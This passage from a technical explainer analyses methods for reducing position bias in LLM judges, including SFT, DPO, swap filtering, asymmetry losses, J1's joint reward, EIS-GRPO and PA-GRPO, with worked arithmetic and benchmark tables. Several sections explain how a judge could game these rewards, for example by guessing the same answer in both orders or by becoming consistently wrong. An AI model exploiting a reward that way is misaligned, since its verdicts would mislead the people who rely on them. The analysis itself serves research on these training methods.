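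SFT lowered consistent accuracy on JudgeBench by more than six points, even though its training set was balanced and consisted of reasoning problems. DPO had little overall effect, lowering consistent accuracy by 2.6 points (nine pairs) on JudgeBench and raising it by about one point on ReasoningJudgeBench.

For both methods, Xu and colleagues collected 20 written judgments of each training pair from a teacher, Llama-3.1-70B. They sorted these into correct and incorrect judgments and used them to build the SFT targets and the DPO pairs. If all 20 verdicts were the same, they kept the training pair but asked the judge for a verdict without reasoning.

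They offer two explanations for the losses. The teacher's text differs from what the judge would have written, so training on it pulls the judge away from its own way of reasoning. Also, a judge that learns by imitation is unlikely to do much better than its teacher.

The second explanation plausibly accounts for the lack of improvement. When prompted as a judge on ReasoningJudgeBench, the teacher had a consistent accuracy of 38.8%, barely above the judge's 37.7% before training. But a limit set by the teacher's accuracy can't explain why SFT lowered the judge's to 33.0%, below both. The mismatch in text is a better candidate, as are two details of the setup that Xu and colleagues did not vary: the SFT learning rate was 20 times the DPO rate, and some examples taught the judge to answer without reasoning.

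The judge's score on ReasoningJudgeBench fell along with its consistency across orders, which dropped from 68.6% to 57.1%. If every output contained a verdict, mean accuracy rose by about a point, so the judge was no worse at picking the better response in any one order.

DPO does not always leave flips unchanged either. Whitehouse and colleagues compared their judge with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained with two rounds of DPO on the same pairs. According to Xu and colleagues, EvalPlanner's training also included both orders. The 8B EvalPlanner flipped on 25.7% of PPE Correctness pairs, compared with 36.8% for Whitehouse and colleagues' judge trained on both orders. But choosing between the two by flip rate alone would mean picking the less accurate judge. EvalPlanner's mean accuracy was 52.7%, compared with 58.8% for Whitehouse and colleagues' judge and 54.4% for the untrained Llama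 model.

### Keeping only labels that survive a swap

When another AI model supplies the labels, a trainer can show it each pair in both orders and keep only the pairs for which it picks the same winner both times. Rubric-ARM applies this filter when using its finished judge to prepare DPO data for a chatbot. The same filter can remove a teacher model's inconsistent labels before a new judge trains on them.

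The filter requires two judgments per pair and discards every pair whose verdict flips when the order is swapped. Going by CompassJudger-7B's results on JudgeBench, it would keep 241 of the 350 pairs, with 71% of the labels correct. Labels from a single order would cover all 350 pairs, but only about 65% would be correct. The gain is useful, but more than a quarter of the remaining labels would still be wrong, and the filter cannot identify them.

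Filtering also leaves mainly the easier pairs, because judges flip most on close comparisons. A judge trained on these might look very stable in training and still rely on position when comparing two responses of similar quality. Filtering doesn't link the two orders during training either. Once the label is fixed, the trainer still has to decide which response comes first.

### Penalising asymmetry in the loss

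A loss term can make the link directly. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, trained a judge at ByteDance that reads two responses, answers whether one is better than the other with a single "yes" or "no", and writes no reasoning. They put both orders of each pair in the same batch and minimised

loss = cross-entropy + ζ × (p − q)²

averaged over the batch. Here p is the probability of "yes" in one order and q is the probability of "no" after the swap. Both answers favour the same response, so a judge unaffected by order would have p = q. The weight ζ was 0.1.

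Suppose the response in question is the better one, and the judge gives p = 0.9 and q = 0.6. The squared difference is 0.09, which adds 0.009 to the loss. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 in one order and −ln 0.6 = 0.511 in the other, for an average of 0.308, so the penalty is about 3% of the total. Xu, Zuo and colleagues kept it small to preserve some difference between the two positions, though they don't explain why they wanted to. The penalty also doesn't depend on the label, so it is zero for a judge with p = q = 0.1, which is almost certain of the wrong answer in both orders.

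Cross-entropy training on both orders already discourages some position bias. On a pair the judge can't tell apart, always favouring the first response might give p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, with an average cross-entropy of 1.52. Moving both probabilities to 0.5 lowers the cross-entropy to 0.69, but lowers the weighted penalty by only 0.08. Supervised training on the verdict thus discourages confidently favouring one position in a way that a reward of 0 or 1 does not. But it acts on probabilities, so a judge with p = 0.51 and q = 0.49 still changes its verdict when the responses are swapped.

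The published results don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because they include no run without it. After training on about 262,000 human-labelled comparisons, the judge's accuracy in the two orders was 68.3% and 68.4% on data like its training set, and 74.4% and 70.5% on unfamiliar prompts. The near-equal accuracies on familiar data don't rule out verdicts that flip when the order is swapped. Whitehouse and colleagues' judge trained on both orders had accuracies within a point of each other on PPE Correctness but flipped on more than a third of the pairs.

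The penalty is also harder to apply to a judge that reasons before it answers. The judge's probability of "yes" depends on the reasoning it samples, so one output in each order gives only a rough estimate of p and q. Comparing p and q properly would require several rollouts per order. GRPO already produces those rollouts, so it is more natural to link the two orders through the reward.

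## Rewarding a verdict only when it is right in both orders

The simplest reward that links the two orders is 1 when the judge is right in both and 0 otherwise. Whitehouse and colleagues call this a verdict consistency reward and tested it in J1, which they presented at ICLR 2026. A pair the judge gets right in only one order earns nothing under this reward, whereas an accuracy reward would give it half as much as a pair the judge gets right in both.

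### From a request to a training batch

In the chat part of J1's 22,000 training pairs, the worse response answers a modified version of the request. Whitehouse and colleagues give the example of a puzzle about a table, a bag and a box in a line. In the original, the table is to the right of the bag and to the left of the box, but the bag is to the right of the box, which is impossible. The modified puzzle changes these relations so that the order bag, box, table satisfies them all, which makes "possible" the right answer to it but the wrong answer to the original. Both responses go through the statements one by one in much the same style, so the judge can't easily tell which is right without solving the puzzle.

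Both orders of each pair then go into the same training batch. The reward for one order depends on the verdicts in the other, and batching them together ensures that both sets of verdicts come from the same version of the judge. The judge samples five rollouts per order at temperature 1.0, for a total of ten judgments per pair. The trainer computes the rewards and updates the judge with GRPO.

### Which verdicts belong together

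The judge gives five verdicts in each order, so "right in both orders" could mean several things. Whitehouse and colleagues do not state how they match verdicts across orders, and the choice affects what the judge learns.

The obvious rule pairs each rollout in one order with one in the other, first with first, second with second, and so on. Suppose the judge is right in four of its five rollouts in the original order and in two of five after the swap. At most two of the four right judgments can then earn a reward. The others get 0, the same as the wrong one, because the judgments paired with them were wrong. This rule is unbiased but noisy, because chance determines which of the right judgments the update reinforces.

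A trainer could remove that noise by comparing each rollout with all five in the other order and averaging the results. Each right judgment in the original order would then receive a reward of 2/5 = 0.4, and the wrong one 0. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation within the group, which cancels the factor of 0.4. The advantages are +0.5 for the right judgments and −2 for the wrong one, the same as with an accuracy reward. If the trainer computes advantages separately for each order, averaging therefore turns the joint reward back into an accuracy reward, except when every verdict in the other order is wrong and the group produces no update.

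In *MJ1*, a judge for responses that contain images, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) describe how they check each judgment in the opposite order. They copy the finished judgment, swap the two responses in the prompt, and swap every reference to them in the judge's written observations. They then delete the final evaluation and scores from the copy, and the judge rewrites them at temperature 0, always picking the most likely token. Each rollout is therefore paired with one copy that shares most of its reasoning. This takes less computation than a second full judgment, but it is a weaker test. If the order of the responses influenced the judge's observations, the copy keeps that influence and the check won't detect it.

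### Why the weaker order gets the larger push

Take one pair, and let p be the judge's chance of being right when the better response comes first and q its chance when the better response comes second. The judge samples its rollouts separately, so for a given pair the two verdicts are independent. With one partner per rollout, the expected reward is

expected joint reward = p × q

Raising q by a small amount raises this product by p times that amount, and the same holds with p and q swapped. The gain from improving in one order is therefore proportional to the judge's current accuracy in the other.

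Suppose a judge is right with probability p = 0.9 in one order and q = 0.3 in the other. Its average accuracy is 0.60, but its joint reward is 0.27. Raising q to 0.4 adds 0.09 to the joint reward, while raising p to 1.0 adds 0.03. Either change would add 0.05 to a reward based on average accuracy. In this example, the joint reward rises three times as much for an improvement in the weaker order as for the same improvement in the stronger one.

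The earlier model of content (θ) and position (β) shows what this does to the bias itself. If β rises while θ stays fixed, p goes up and q goes down. Differentiating the two rewards with respect to β gives

accuracy reward: (p − q) × (1 − p − q)

joint reward: −2pq × (p − q)

When a judge favours the first slot, p is larger than q, and a negative value means the reward pushes β down. The joint reward does this if the judge is sometimes right in both orders, but the accuracy reward does it only when p + q is above 1, meaning the judge is right more often than not.

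| p | q | Average accuracy | Joint reward | Effect of accuracy reward on β | Effect of joint reward on β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | −0.12 | −0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.07 | +0.12 | −0.08 |

In the middle row, the judge has no idea which response is better. An accuracy reward does not change the position bias in that row and makes it worse in the bottom row. The joint reward's advantage here matters because judges flip most on close comparisons. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the numbers in these rows but not their signs, provided each rollout has one partner.

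Averaged over pairs, the joint reward is the judge's consistent accuracy on its training data. The drawback is that the judge can raise it just by guessing the same response in both orders. On pairs it can't tell apart, this doubles its average reward from 0.25, for independent guesses, to 0.5. Any rule that picks the same response in both orders has this effect, including one based on response length.

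The joint reward also gives 0 to both a flip and a pair the judge gets wrong in both orders. When q is close to zero, the judge can stop answering correctly in the strong order and lose almost no reward.

### When every reward in the group is zero

The table also shows the joint reward's effect shrinking as q falls. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, a rollout earns a reward with probability 0.045. The chance that all eight rewards in a group are zero is

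(1 − 0.045)⁸ = 0.955⁸ ≈ 0.69

The judge therefore learns nothing from about 69% of such groups. The other rows below use the same formula, with p fixed at 0.9.

| q | Groups of 5 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 47% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 79% | 69% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 93% | 75% |

J1 uses groups of five, which correspond to the least favourable column. The pairs that produce no update are also the ones where the judge relies most on position.

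Even an accuracy reward would produce eight zeros in the weak order 66% of the time when q = 0.05. Most of the loss from using the joint reward is in the strong order, where the joint rewards are all zero in 69% of groups, whereas all eight accuracy rewards would be equal in only 43%. If every verdict in one order is wrong, the joint rewards are zero in both orders.

At the extreme, a judge that always writes A has p = 1 and q = 0. Its joint reward is zero on every pair, so the joint reward, like the accuracy reward, cannot correct it. The judge must sometimes pick the right response when that response is B before the joint reward can reinforce the choice.

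Uniform groups are common. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge trained with GRPO on 262,834 examples, with each pair in both orders. In 78% of groups, every sample chose the same side. That figure includes both all-right and all-wrong groups, so it doesn't show how often a joint reward would have been zero for every sample. The judge also writes a helpfulness score for each response, and the reward also penalizes scores that are far from the labelled ones. These scores can differ between samples that reach the same verdict, so uniform groups can still produce an update.

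Larger groups also help, as the last column shows, but they take more compute. An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over more tokens, might vary the judge's outputs enough to get the occasional right answer in the weak order with less compute, but it did not help when Whitehouse and colleagues tried it in training on correct verdicts. The judge's outputs became longer and more repetitive, and its consistent accuracy on JudgeBench was 39.4%, compared with 42.0% without the bonus.

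### The effect on an 8B judge

Whitehouse and colleagues compared two versions of their 8B judge, each trained on both orders of every pair. One version earned a reward for each correct verdict, and the other earned one only when it was right in both orders.

| Benchmark | Reward | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, swapped order | Consistent accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | Each correct verdict | 59.2% | 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
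| PPE Correctness | Right in both orders | 58.4% | 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| JudgeBench | Each correct verdict | 63.1% | 51.4% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| JudgeBench | Right in both orders | 52.3% | 64.6% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

On PPE Correctness, the flip rate fell by 8.1 points and consistent accuracy rose by 4.8 points. If the pairs, about 12,700 in all, are independent, the sampling error on the change in flip rate is at most 1.4 points, however the two judges' flips overlap. The drop is large compared with the effect of the data changes, since adding the second order had left the flip rate unchanged.

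The judge became more consistent, but its accuracy in each order barely changed and, if anything, fell slightly. Many of the pairs on which it stopped flipping must therefore have become pairs it gets wrong in both orders, which the reward permits.

Some of the gain in consistent accuracy may also come from giving a readable verdict more often. For the judge with the joint reward, consistent accuracy plus half the flip rate matches the mean accuracy of 58.3%, as it should when every output contains a verdict. For the other judge, the sum is 57.5% but the mean accuracy is 58.8%. Most likely, this judge was right in one order and gave no readable verdict in the other on about 2.6% of pairs. Finishing those judgments could account for up to 2.6 of the 4.8 points gained. It would not explain the drop in flips, because the gap suggests that the evaluation did not count these pairs as flips.

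The JudgeBench result is much weaker. The flip rate fell from 27.7% to 26.0% (97 pairs to 91), which is well within sampling error. Consistent accuracy rose by 12 pairs, which is distinguishable from chance only if the two judges differed on fewer than about 37 pairs.

On JudgeBench, the judge's accuracy also still differs by 12 points between the two orders, about as much as before, but it is now higher in the swapped order. Of the 91 verdicts that flipped when the order changed, about 67 were right only in the swapped order and 24 only in the original. Guessing would rarely produce such an uneven split, so the order of the responses still systematically affected this judge's verdicts.

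Both comparisons use one trained judge per reward. The PPE Correctness result is too large to be sampling error in the test pairs, but a second training run with the same reward might well produce a different figure.

### Penalties for wrong verdicts and rewards for format

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried two smaller changes to the accuracy reward. One gave wrong verdicts a negative reward instead of 0. The other added a reward for enclosing the reasoning in the required tags.

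| Reward | PPE | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts only | 59.8% | 85.7% | 42.0% | 73.4% | 48.3% |
| With negative reward | 59.6% | 85.4% | 44.9% | 70.8% | 42.0% |
| With format reward | 59.3% | 85.6% | 40.3% | 71.8% | 49.3% |

PPE here combines the correctness pairs with pairs labelled by human voters. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and is not swayed by attractive style, and FollowBenchEval tests whether it can tell which response meets a list of constraints. The figures for JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are consistent accuracies.

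They conclude that both changes slightly worsen the results. The average over the five benchmarks falls, but some individual scores rise. With the negative reward, one of the two largest score shifts is a loss on FollowBenchEval that amounts to 13 of its 205 pairs.

GRPO's arithmetic suggests that the negative reward should have made almost no difference. If −1 replaces 0 in the February example, where six of eight verdicts were right, the mean becomes 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866. The right verdicts then get an advantage of 0.5/0.866 ≈ +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.5/0.866 ≈ −1.73, the same as before. Any two reward values give the same advantages, as long as the right verdict gets the higher one. A third value for unreadable outputs could make a difference, but only until the judge reliably gives a verdict.

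If so, most of the gap between the first two rows comes from variation between training runs and the small size of some test sets. The gap therefore gives a rough idea of how much noise to expect in the joint reward's results. A change that should hardly matter moved consistent accuracy on JudgeBench by 2.9 points, so the joint reward's 3.4-point gain there is unremarkable. On PPE, the same change moved accuracy by only 0.2 points. Flip rates for these runs would have been a better basis for comparison, but an 8.1-point drop still looks far too large to be noise.

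A format reward soon stops mattering for a similar reason. Once every rollout in a group uses the tags correctly, each earns the same bonus, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The format reward matters more when every verdict reward in the group is zero, because the model can then learn only from differences in format. This could happen often with a sparse joint reward. Kumar and colleagues, whose reward also includes a format term, avoid the problem by skipping a training example when none of the original judgments is right.

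### The headline judges

The 8B judge in J1's main results scores 59.2% on PPE Correctness and 42.0% on JudgeBench. These scores match those of the judge rewarded for each correct verdict, not the one trained with the joint reward. Whitehouse and colleagues chose between models by their accuracy on RewardBench, which they measured on a single random order of each pair. That measure would miss an improvement that appears only when the two orders are compared.

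The final version of the paper keeps the 8B comparison unchanged and adds a 32B judge based on the open-weight Qwen3-32B. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the 32B judge trained only on pairwise comparisons has a mean accuracy of 74.4% on PPE Correctness and flips or ties on 14.5% of pairs, about half the rate of the 8B judge with the joint reward. A 32B judge also trained to score responses one at a time had a higher accuracy of 76.5% but flipped or tied on 17.0% of pairs.

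The paper reports no comparison of the two rewards at 32B or 70B. A stronger judge would be right in its weak order more often, so fewer of its groups would get all-zero rewards. It would also have fewer flips to remove, and the 8B results don't show which effect matters more.

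## Comparing the two orders when the update is computed

J1 links the two orders through a joint reward. Xu and colleagues keep an ordinary reward for each verdict and link the orders one step later, when the trainer turns rewards into advantages. They used their algorithm, Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), to train Salesforce's J4R judge. "Initial state" is the reinforcement-learning term for the prompt. Two prompts are equivalent if they differ only in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of the responses.

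Unlike in J1, a correct verdict still earns its full reward if the judge contradicts it after the swap. Comparing the two orders changes only the size of the update.

### One advantage from two averages

For each training pair, the judge writes 32 judgments, 16 in each order. A judgment earns 1 if its verdict matches the label for that order and 0 if not, plus 0.5 for correct formatting or minus 0.5 for incorrect formatting. The advantage of a rollout is then

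advantage = (R − M)/S + (R − m)/s

where

- R is the rollout's own reward,
- M and S are the mean and standard deviation of all 32 rewards,
- m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards in the rollout's own order.

The pooled term, (R − M)/S, compares the rollout with judgments from both orders. The within-order term, (R − m)/s, is the ordinary GRPO advantage for a group of 16.

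The trainer applies each advantage to the prompt that produced the rollout. Xu and colleagues contrast this with NoisyRollout, a method for models that read images, which samples some outputs from distorted images but updates the model as if they all came from the originals. This would be a serious mistake for a pairwise judge, because a judgment that correctly ends in B after the swap would count as a success for the original prompt, where the right letter is A.

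The formula also works for more than two versions of a prompt. A trainer could reword the instructions or shuffle the options of a multiple-choice question, as long as each version has its own correct label.

### The worked example, recomputed

Xu and colleagues illustrate the formula with a judge that does well in one order and badly in the other. In the strong order, twelve judgments earn 1.5 and four earn 1.0. In the weak order, twelve earn 0 and four earn 1.0. (J4R's own reward can only total 1.5, 0.5 or −0.5, so the numbers are purely illustrative.)

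The strong order has a mean of 1.375 and a standard deviation of 0.217, and the weak order has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Over all 32 rewards, the mean is 26/32 = 0.8125. The mean of the squared rewards is 35/32 = 1.094, so the standard deviation is √(1.094 − 0.8125²) ≈ 0.658. The advantages are:

| Order | Reward | Rollouts | Within-order term | Pooled term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
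| Strong | 1.5 | 12 | +0.577 | +1.044 | +1.621 |
| Strong | 1.0 | 4 | −1.732 | +0.285 | −1.447 |
| Weak | 1.0 | 4 | +1.732 | +0.285 | +2.017 |
| Weak | 0 | 12 | −0.577 | −1.234 | −1.811 |

The paper prints 1.732 as the pooled value for a reward of 1.0 in the weak order. This must be a misprint, since every reward of 1.0 gets the same pooled value, (1.0 − 0.8125)/0.658 ≈ 0.285. The paper's total of 2.017 also requires 0.285.

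In the weak order, the judge's best reward is 1.0, which it earns only a quarter of the time. Ordinary GRPO would give these judgments an advantage of +1.732. In the pooled calculation, the twelve rewards of 1.5 from the strong order raise the average, so a reward of 1.0 is barely above it and gets about a sixth of that advantage. The pooled term also gives +0.285 to the worst judgments in the strong order, even though training should discourage them.

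The effect is larger when successes are rarer. Suppose every judgment has the right format, and the judge is right in 15 of 16 rollouts in the strong order and 1 of 16 in the weak one. The pooled term gives the one success in the weak order +1, while the within-order term gives it +3.87 because it divides by that order's small standard deviation. The larger value is useful for a judge with a strong position bias, since the weak order is a very hard prompt for it and successes there are rare. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, treats the same property as a flaw because it gives very easy and very hard prompts larger advantages than evenly split ones.

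### How far pooling links the orders

Xu and colleagues argue that the pooled term teaches the judge to treat the two orders as equivalent. The arithmetic gives less support for this than the table suggests. The pooled term splits into two parts:

(R − M)/S = (R − m)/S + (m − M)/S

The term (R − m)/S compares a rollout with the others in its own order. The other term, (m − M)/S, is the same for all 16 rollouts in an order. In the example, it is +0.85 for the strong order and −0.85 for the weak one.

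*SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, restates the standard lemma that adding the same constant to the advantage of every possible output for a prompt leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of those outputs must sum to one, so they cannot all increase. Averaged over many groups, the pooled term therefore acts like a second accuracy reward, and the two orders affect each other only through the shared standard deviation S.

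In practice, the cancellation is approximate because GRPO averages the update over the length of each judgment, clips large changes, and estimates the means from the same rollouts it is scoring. These are side effects of the implementation, and none of them would obviously make a judge insensitive to order.

The earlier model of content (θ) and position (β) illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time in the strong order and 20% in the weak one. The two terms together make a right verdict's advantage 4.5 higher than a wrong one's in both orders. On average, the update therefore leaves β unchanged, whereas J1's joint reward would lower it. In this model, EIS-GRPO always pushes β in the same direction as a plain accuracy reward.

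Pooling may still help by making training less erratic. If the judge is right only 5% of the time in the weak order, about 44% of groups of 16 judgments in that order contain no correct verdict (0.95¹⁶). The within-order term is then zero for all 16 judgments. If the other order had some successes, the pooled term is negative for all 16, which lowers their probability and leaves slightly more for other judgments, including correct ones. Groups that do contain a success get a correspondingly smaller push from the pooled term, so the average update stays the same but is spread over more groups.

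Pooling the two orders gives the judge that always writes A an advantage of +1 in one order and −1 in the other, whereas both earlier rewards gave it advantages of zero. But if the judge gives the letter B no probability at all, an update still can't get it to write B.

On this analysis, adding the pooled term to ordinary GRPO should make only a modest difference. The published experiments show a larger one.

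### Training J4R

Xu and colleagues trained on about 10,000 pairs of answers. The questions came from the training sets of MATH, which contains competition mathematics problems, and ReClor, which contains logical-reasoning questions about reading passages from standardised tests. The answers came from Llama-3.3-70B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Each model generated 20 answers per question.

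They trained two judges with 7 billion parameters each. J4R-CJ-7B started from CompassJudger-7B, and J4R-Qwen-Inst-7B started from a general chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training ran on one machine with eight H200 GPUs. By the end, J4R-CJ-7B's judgments were nearly 50% longer than at the start.

The team also built ReasoningJudgeBench, because JudgeBench is small and covers few kinds of reasoning. They had GPT-4o answer each source question 20 times, then kept the right and wrong answers closest in length so that a judge couldn't rely on length to tell them apart. GPT-4.1-mini supplied some of the mathematics pairs because GPT-4o produced too few. The benchmark has 1,483 pairs: 598 on multi-hop reasoning (which takes several linked steps), 325 on everyday reasoning, 300 on specialist subjects and 260 on mathematics.

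### What the pooled term changed

The most informative comparison for J4R is with GRPO on duplicated data using 16 rollouts per copy, which has the same total number of rollouts and updates but uses only the within-order term. All the runs below start from CompassJudger-7B, and the mean accuracies assume that every output contained a verdict.

| Advantage | Benchmark | Consistent accuracy | Swap consistency | Mean accuracy |
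|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | JudgeBench | 49.14% | 68.86% | 64.7% |
| Within-order term only | JudgeBench | 51.14% | 76.00% | 63.1% |
| Pooled term only | JudgeBench | 49.14% | 69.43% | 64.4% |
| Both terms (J4R) | JudgeBench | 56.86% | 81.14% | 66.3% |
| No training | ReasoningJudgeBench | 37.69% | 68.58% | 53.4% |
| Within-order term only | ReasoningJudgeBench | 38.84% | 71.61% | 53.0% |
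| Pooled term only | ReasoningJudgeBench | 37.96% | 68.58% | 53.7% |
| Both terms (J4R) | ReasoningJudgeBench | 45.04% | 80.51% | 54.8% |

On ReasoningJudgeBench, adding the pooled term cut the flip rate from 28.4% to 19.5%. If the pairs are independent, the sampling error on that difference is at most about 3.5 points, however much the two judges' flips overlap. On JudgeBench, flips fell from 84 to 66, which could be chance. Training on duplicated data for twice as long gave a swap consistency of 77.95% on ReasoningJudgeBench, close to J4R's, but consistent accuracy was three points lower than J4R's.

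Training with the pooled term alone barely changed the judge. On JudgeBench, it was right in both orders on 172 pairs, as many as before training, and flipped on two fewer. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the pooled term reinforcing rare successes only weakly, but that explanation seems incomplete. With verdict rewards of 0 or 1 and a judge that is right in 12 of 16 rollouts in one order and 4 of 16 in the other, a right verdict's pooled advantage exceeds a wrong one's by 2, compared with 2.31 for the within-order term. This difference should slow learning a little, not stop it. The constant in the pooled term adds noise to each update, which may partly explain the result, or the run may just have gone badly.

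The paper reports only one trained judge per setting, so it doesn't show how much results vary between runs. It also doesn't include a run with the within-order term counted twice, which would show whether J4R gained from pooling or just from larger advantages. The drop in flips is too large to attribute to the test pairs, but its cause is uncertain without these additional runs.

### Where the flips went

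J4R flipped on 177 fewer ReasoningJudgeBench pairs than the untrained judge. It was right in both orders on 109 more pairs and wrong in both on 68 more. On JudgeBench it flipped on 43 fewer pairs, with 27 more right in both orders and 16 more wrong in both. On both benchmarks, the increase in pairs judged right in both orders was a little over 60% of the drop in flips.

A judge that had only learned to repeat its guesses would get about half right. Training on duplicated data for twice as long did slightly worse on ReasoningJudgeBench, at 46%. J4R's split is better, and is roughly what one would expect if position no longer affected the judge's choices and it relied instead on a mildly reliable preference. Alternatively, the judge may have learned to evaluate reasoning a little better.

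However, J4R gave only 41 more correct verdicts than the untrained judge on ReasoningJudgeBench, out of 2,966. If the number of correct verdicts rose or fell by one on each pair where it changed, the increase is distinguishable from chance only if fewer than about 440 pairs changed.

The other judge, J4R-Qwen-Inst-7B, improved more. Its flip rate on ReasoningJudgeBench was 26.4%, down from 42.2% for the chat model it started from. Consistent accuracy rose from 30.2% to 41.6%, and mean accuracy from 51.3% to 54.8%. The chat model had more room to improve because its judgments were barely better than chance and it had more position bias.

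Swap consistency indicates little about a judge's accuracy. On ReasoningJudgeBench, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a swap consistency of 81.7%, about the same as J4R-CJ-7B's. But GPT-4.1 was wrong in both orders on 22% of pairs, compared with 35% for J4R-CJ-7B.

### Group size

Xu and colleagues also varied the total number of rollouts per pair, always splitting them equally between the orders. These results are for ReasoningJudgeBench, and the last two columns are again calculated from the others.

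| Rollouts | Consistent accuracy | Swap consistency | Consistently wrong | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40.93% | 74.92% | 34.0% | 53.5% |
| 24 | 40.66% | 72.49% | 31.8% | 54.4% |
| 32 | 45.04% | 80.51% | 35.5% | 54.8% |
| 64 | 44.71% | 79.97% | 35.3% | 54.7% |

They conclude that EIS-GRPO needs a large enough group to provide a strong contrast between the orders. But swap consistency drops when the group grows from 16 to 24 rollouts, jumps by eight points at 32, and then levels off. Larger groups make uniform rewards steadily less common, so a gradual improvement would be easier to explain.

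The jump in consistency from 24 to 32 rollouts also did little for mean accuracy. Consistent accuracy rose by 4.4 points and the consistently wrong rate by 3.6, so the verdicts that stopped flipping were split almost evenly between right and wrong. A group size of 32 therefore looks clearly better than 24 by consistent accuracy, but only slightly better by mean accuracy. Larger groups take longer to sample but need no more GPU memory, since the updates run one after another.

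### Losses on chat, and other limits

Training on reasoning problems made J4R-CJ-7B worse at some other comparisons. Its score fell from 83.26% to 77.83% on HHH, a benchmark of helpfulness and safety, and from 70.00% to 67.69% on LFQA, a benchmark of long answers to open questions. Its score rose from 64.23% to 66.91% on InstruSum, a summarisation benchmark. J4R-Qwen-Inst-7B improved on all three, with its largest gain on LFQA, from 50.77% to 62.69%.

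The losses probably come from the training data rather than the algorithm, since specialising a good general judge often makes it worse at other tasks. But Xu and colleagues report no chat scores for ordinary GRPO trained on the same pairs, so they can't tell which caused the losses. Someone training a judge for chat responses would need to mix in chat pairs. Nobody has shown that EIS-GRPO works as well on labels from human preferences.

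Some of the test questions also resemble the training questions. ReasoningJudgeBench takes 289 of its pairs from ReClor's validation set, and J4R trained on ReClor's training set. J4R-CJ-7B's consistent accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the multi-hop group, which includes the ReClor pairs, and by 10.8 points on mathematics, but by only 4.3 points each on everyday reasoning and specialist subjects. JudgeBench and PPE come from other teams, so the improvements there are stronger evidence that the judge learned something beyond its training material.

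Both judges are small, so we don't know whether larger ones would benefit. The paper compares J4R-CJ-7B favourably with judges several times its size, but that ranking depends partly on the prompt. With the prompt Xu and colleagues chose, CompassJudger-32B had a consistent accuracy of 54.57% on JudgeBench, below J4R's 56.86%. They measured 59.14% with CompassJudger-32B's original prompt, which has the judge solve the problem before comparing the answers.

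The age of the training responses may matter too. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on answers from older, weaker chatbots and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On mathematics, all nine combinations of model and training method lost consistent accuracy, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The training methods were SFT, DPO and a mixture of the two, so the result doesn't transfer directly to EIS-GRPO. But J4R was trained on answers from models released in 2024, and its consistency may not hold on answers from current models.

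### Related methods

No other team appears to have published a replication of EIS-GRPO, but independent evidence supports its premise that ordinary training leaves much of the position bias in place. In *ConsistRM* (2026), a study of self-training for judges, the plain fine-tuning baseline improved results by only 1.4 points when a judge got credit only if it was consistent in both orders.

Several later methods also put both orders in one group. Kumar and colleagues sample 32 judgments for each training example and add the 32 swapped copies, making a group of 64. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) combines pooled advantages with a reward for agreement.

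Another approach weights the advantages by the position bias observed during training. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a judge that initially gave higher scores to the second response. During reinforcement learning, its average preference for the first response moved towards 50% even without the weighting, but it kept swinging from batch to batch. The weighting visibly reduced these swings. However, a judge that prefers each position equally often can still change its verdict frequently when the responses are swapped.

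## Adding a separate bonus for agreement between orders

A trainer can also reward correctness and agreement separately. The judge gets one reward for picking the better response and another for picking the same response after the swap, even if that response is the wrong one. PA-GRPO (Permutation-Aware GRPO), the method in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, uses both rewards.

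For each pair, the judge writes eight judgments in each order. A right verdict gets +1 and a wrong one −1. The trainer then matches the first judgment in one order with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on. If two matched verdicts name the same response, both judgments gain w; otherwise both lose w. Two terms for length and format add or subtract at most 0.4. A judgment's advantage is its reward minus the mean of all 16 rewards, divided by their standard deviation. J4R uses the same pooled term but also has a within-order term.

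### What a pair of verdicts earns

Leaving aside length and format, two matched judgments together earn the following amounts. The last column gives the total under J1's joint reward.

| Verdicts | Total | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice | 2 + 2w | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Right once | −2w | −1 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wrong twice | −2 + 2w | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The total reward is higher for being wrong in both orders than for being right in only one when −2 + 2w is greater than −2w, or when w is above 0.5. The paper's default is w = 1. At that weight, a judge that is right in one order and wrong in the other would raise its total from −2 to 0 by getting both wrong. Getting both right would raise the total far more, but on a pair the judge can't work out, getting both wrong may be easier to learn. The joint reward is zero for either failure, so it doesn't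 favor one over the other.

However, GRPO updates each judgment using only that judgment's own reward, not the sum of the two, so the part of the agreement bonus that goes to its partner has no effect on it. If the partner is wrong, a right verdict earns 1 − w and a wrong one earns −1 + w. The update therefore favours agreeing with a wrong partner only when w is above 1. At the default of w = 1, both verdicts earn the same reward.

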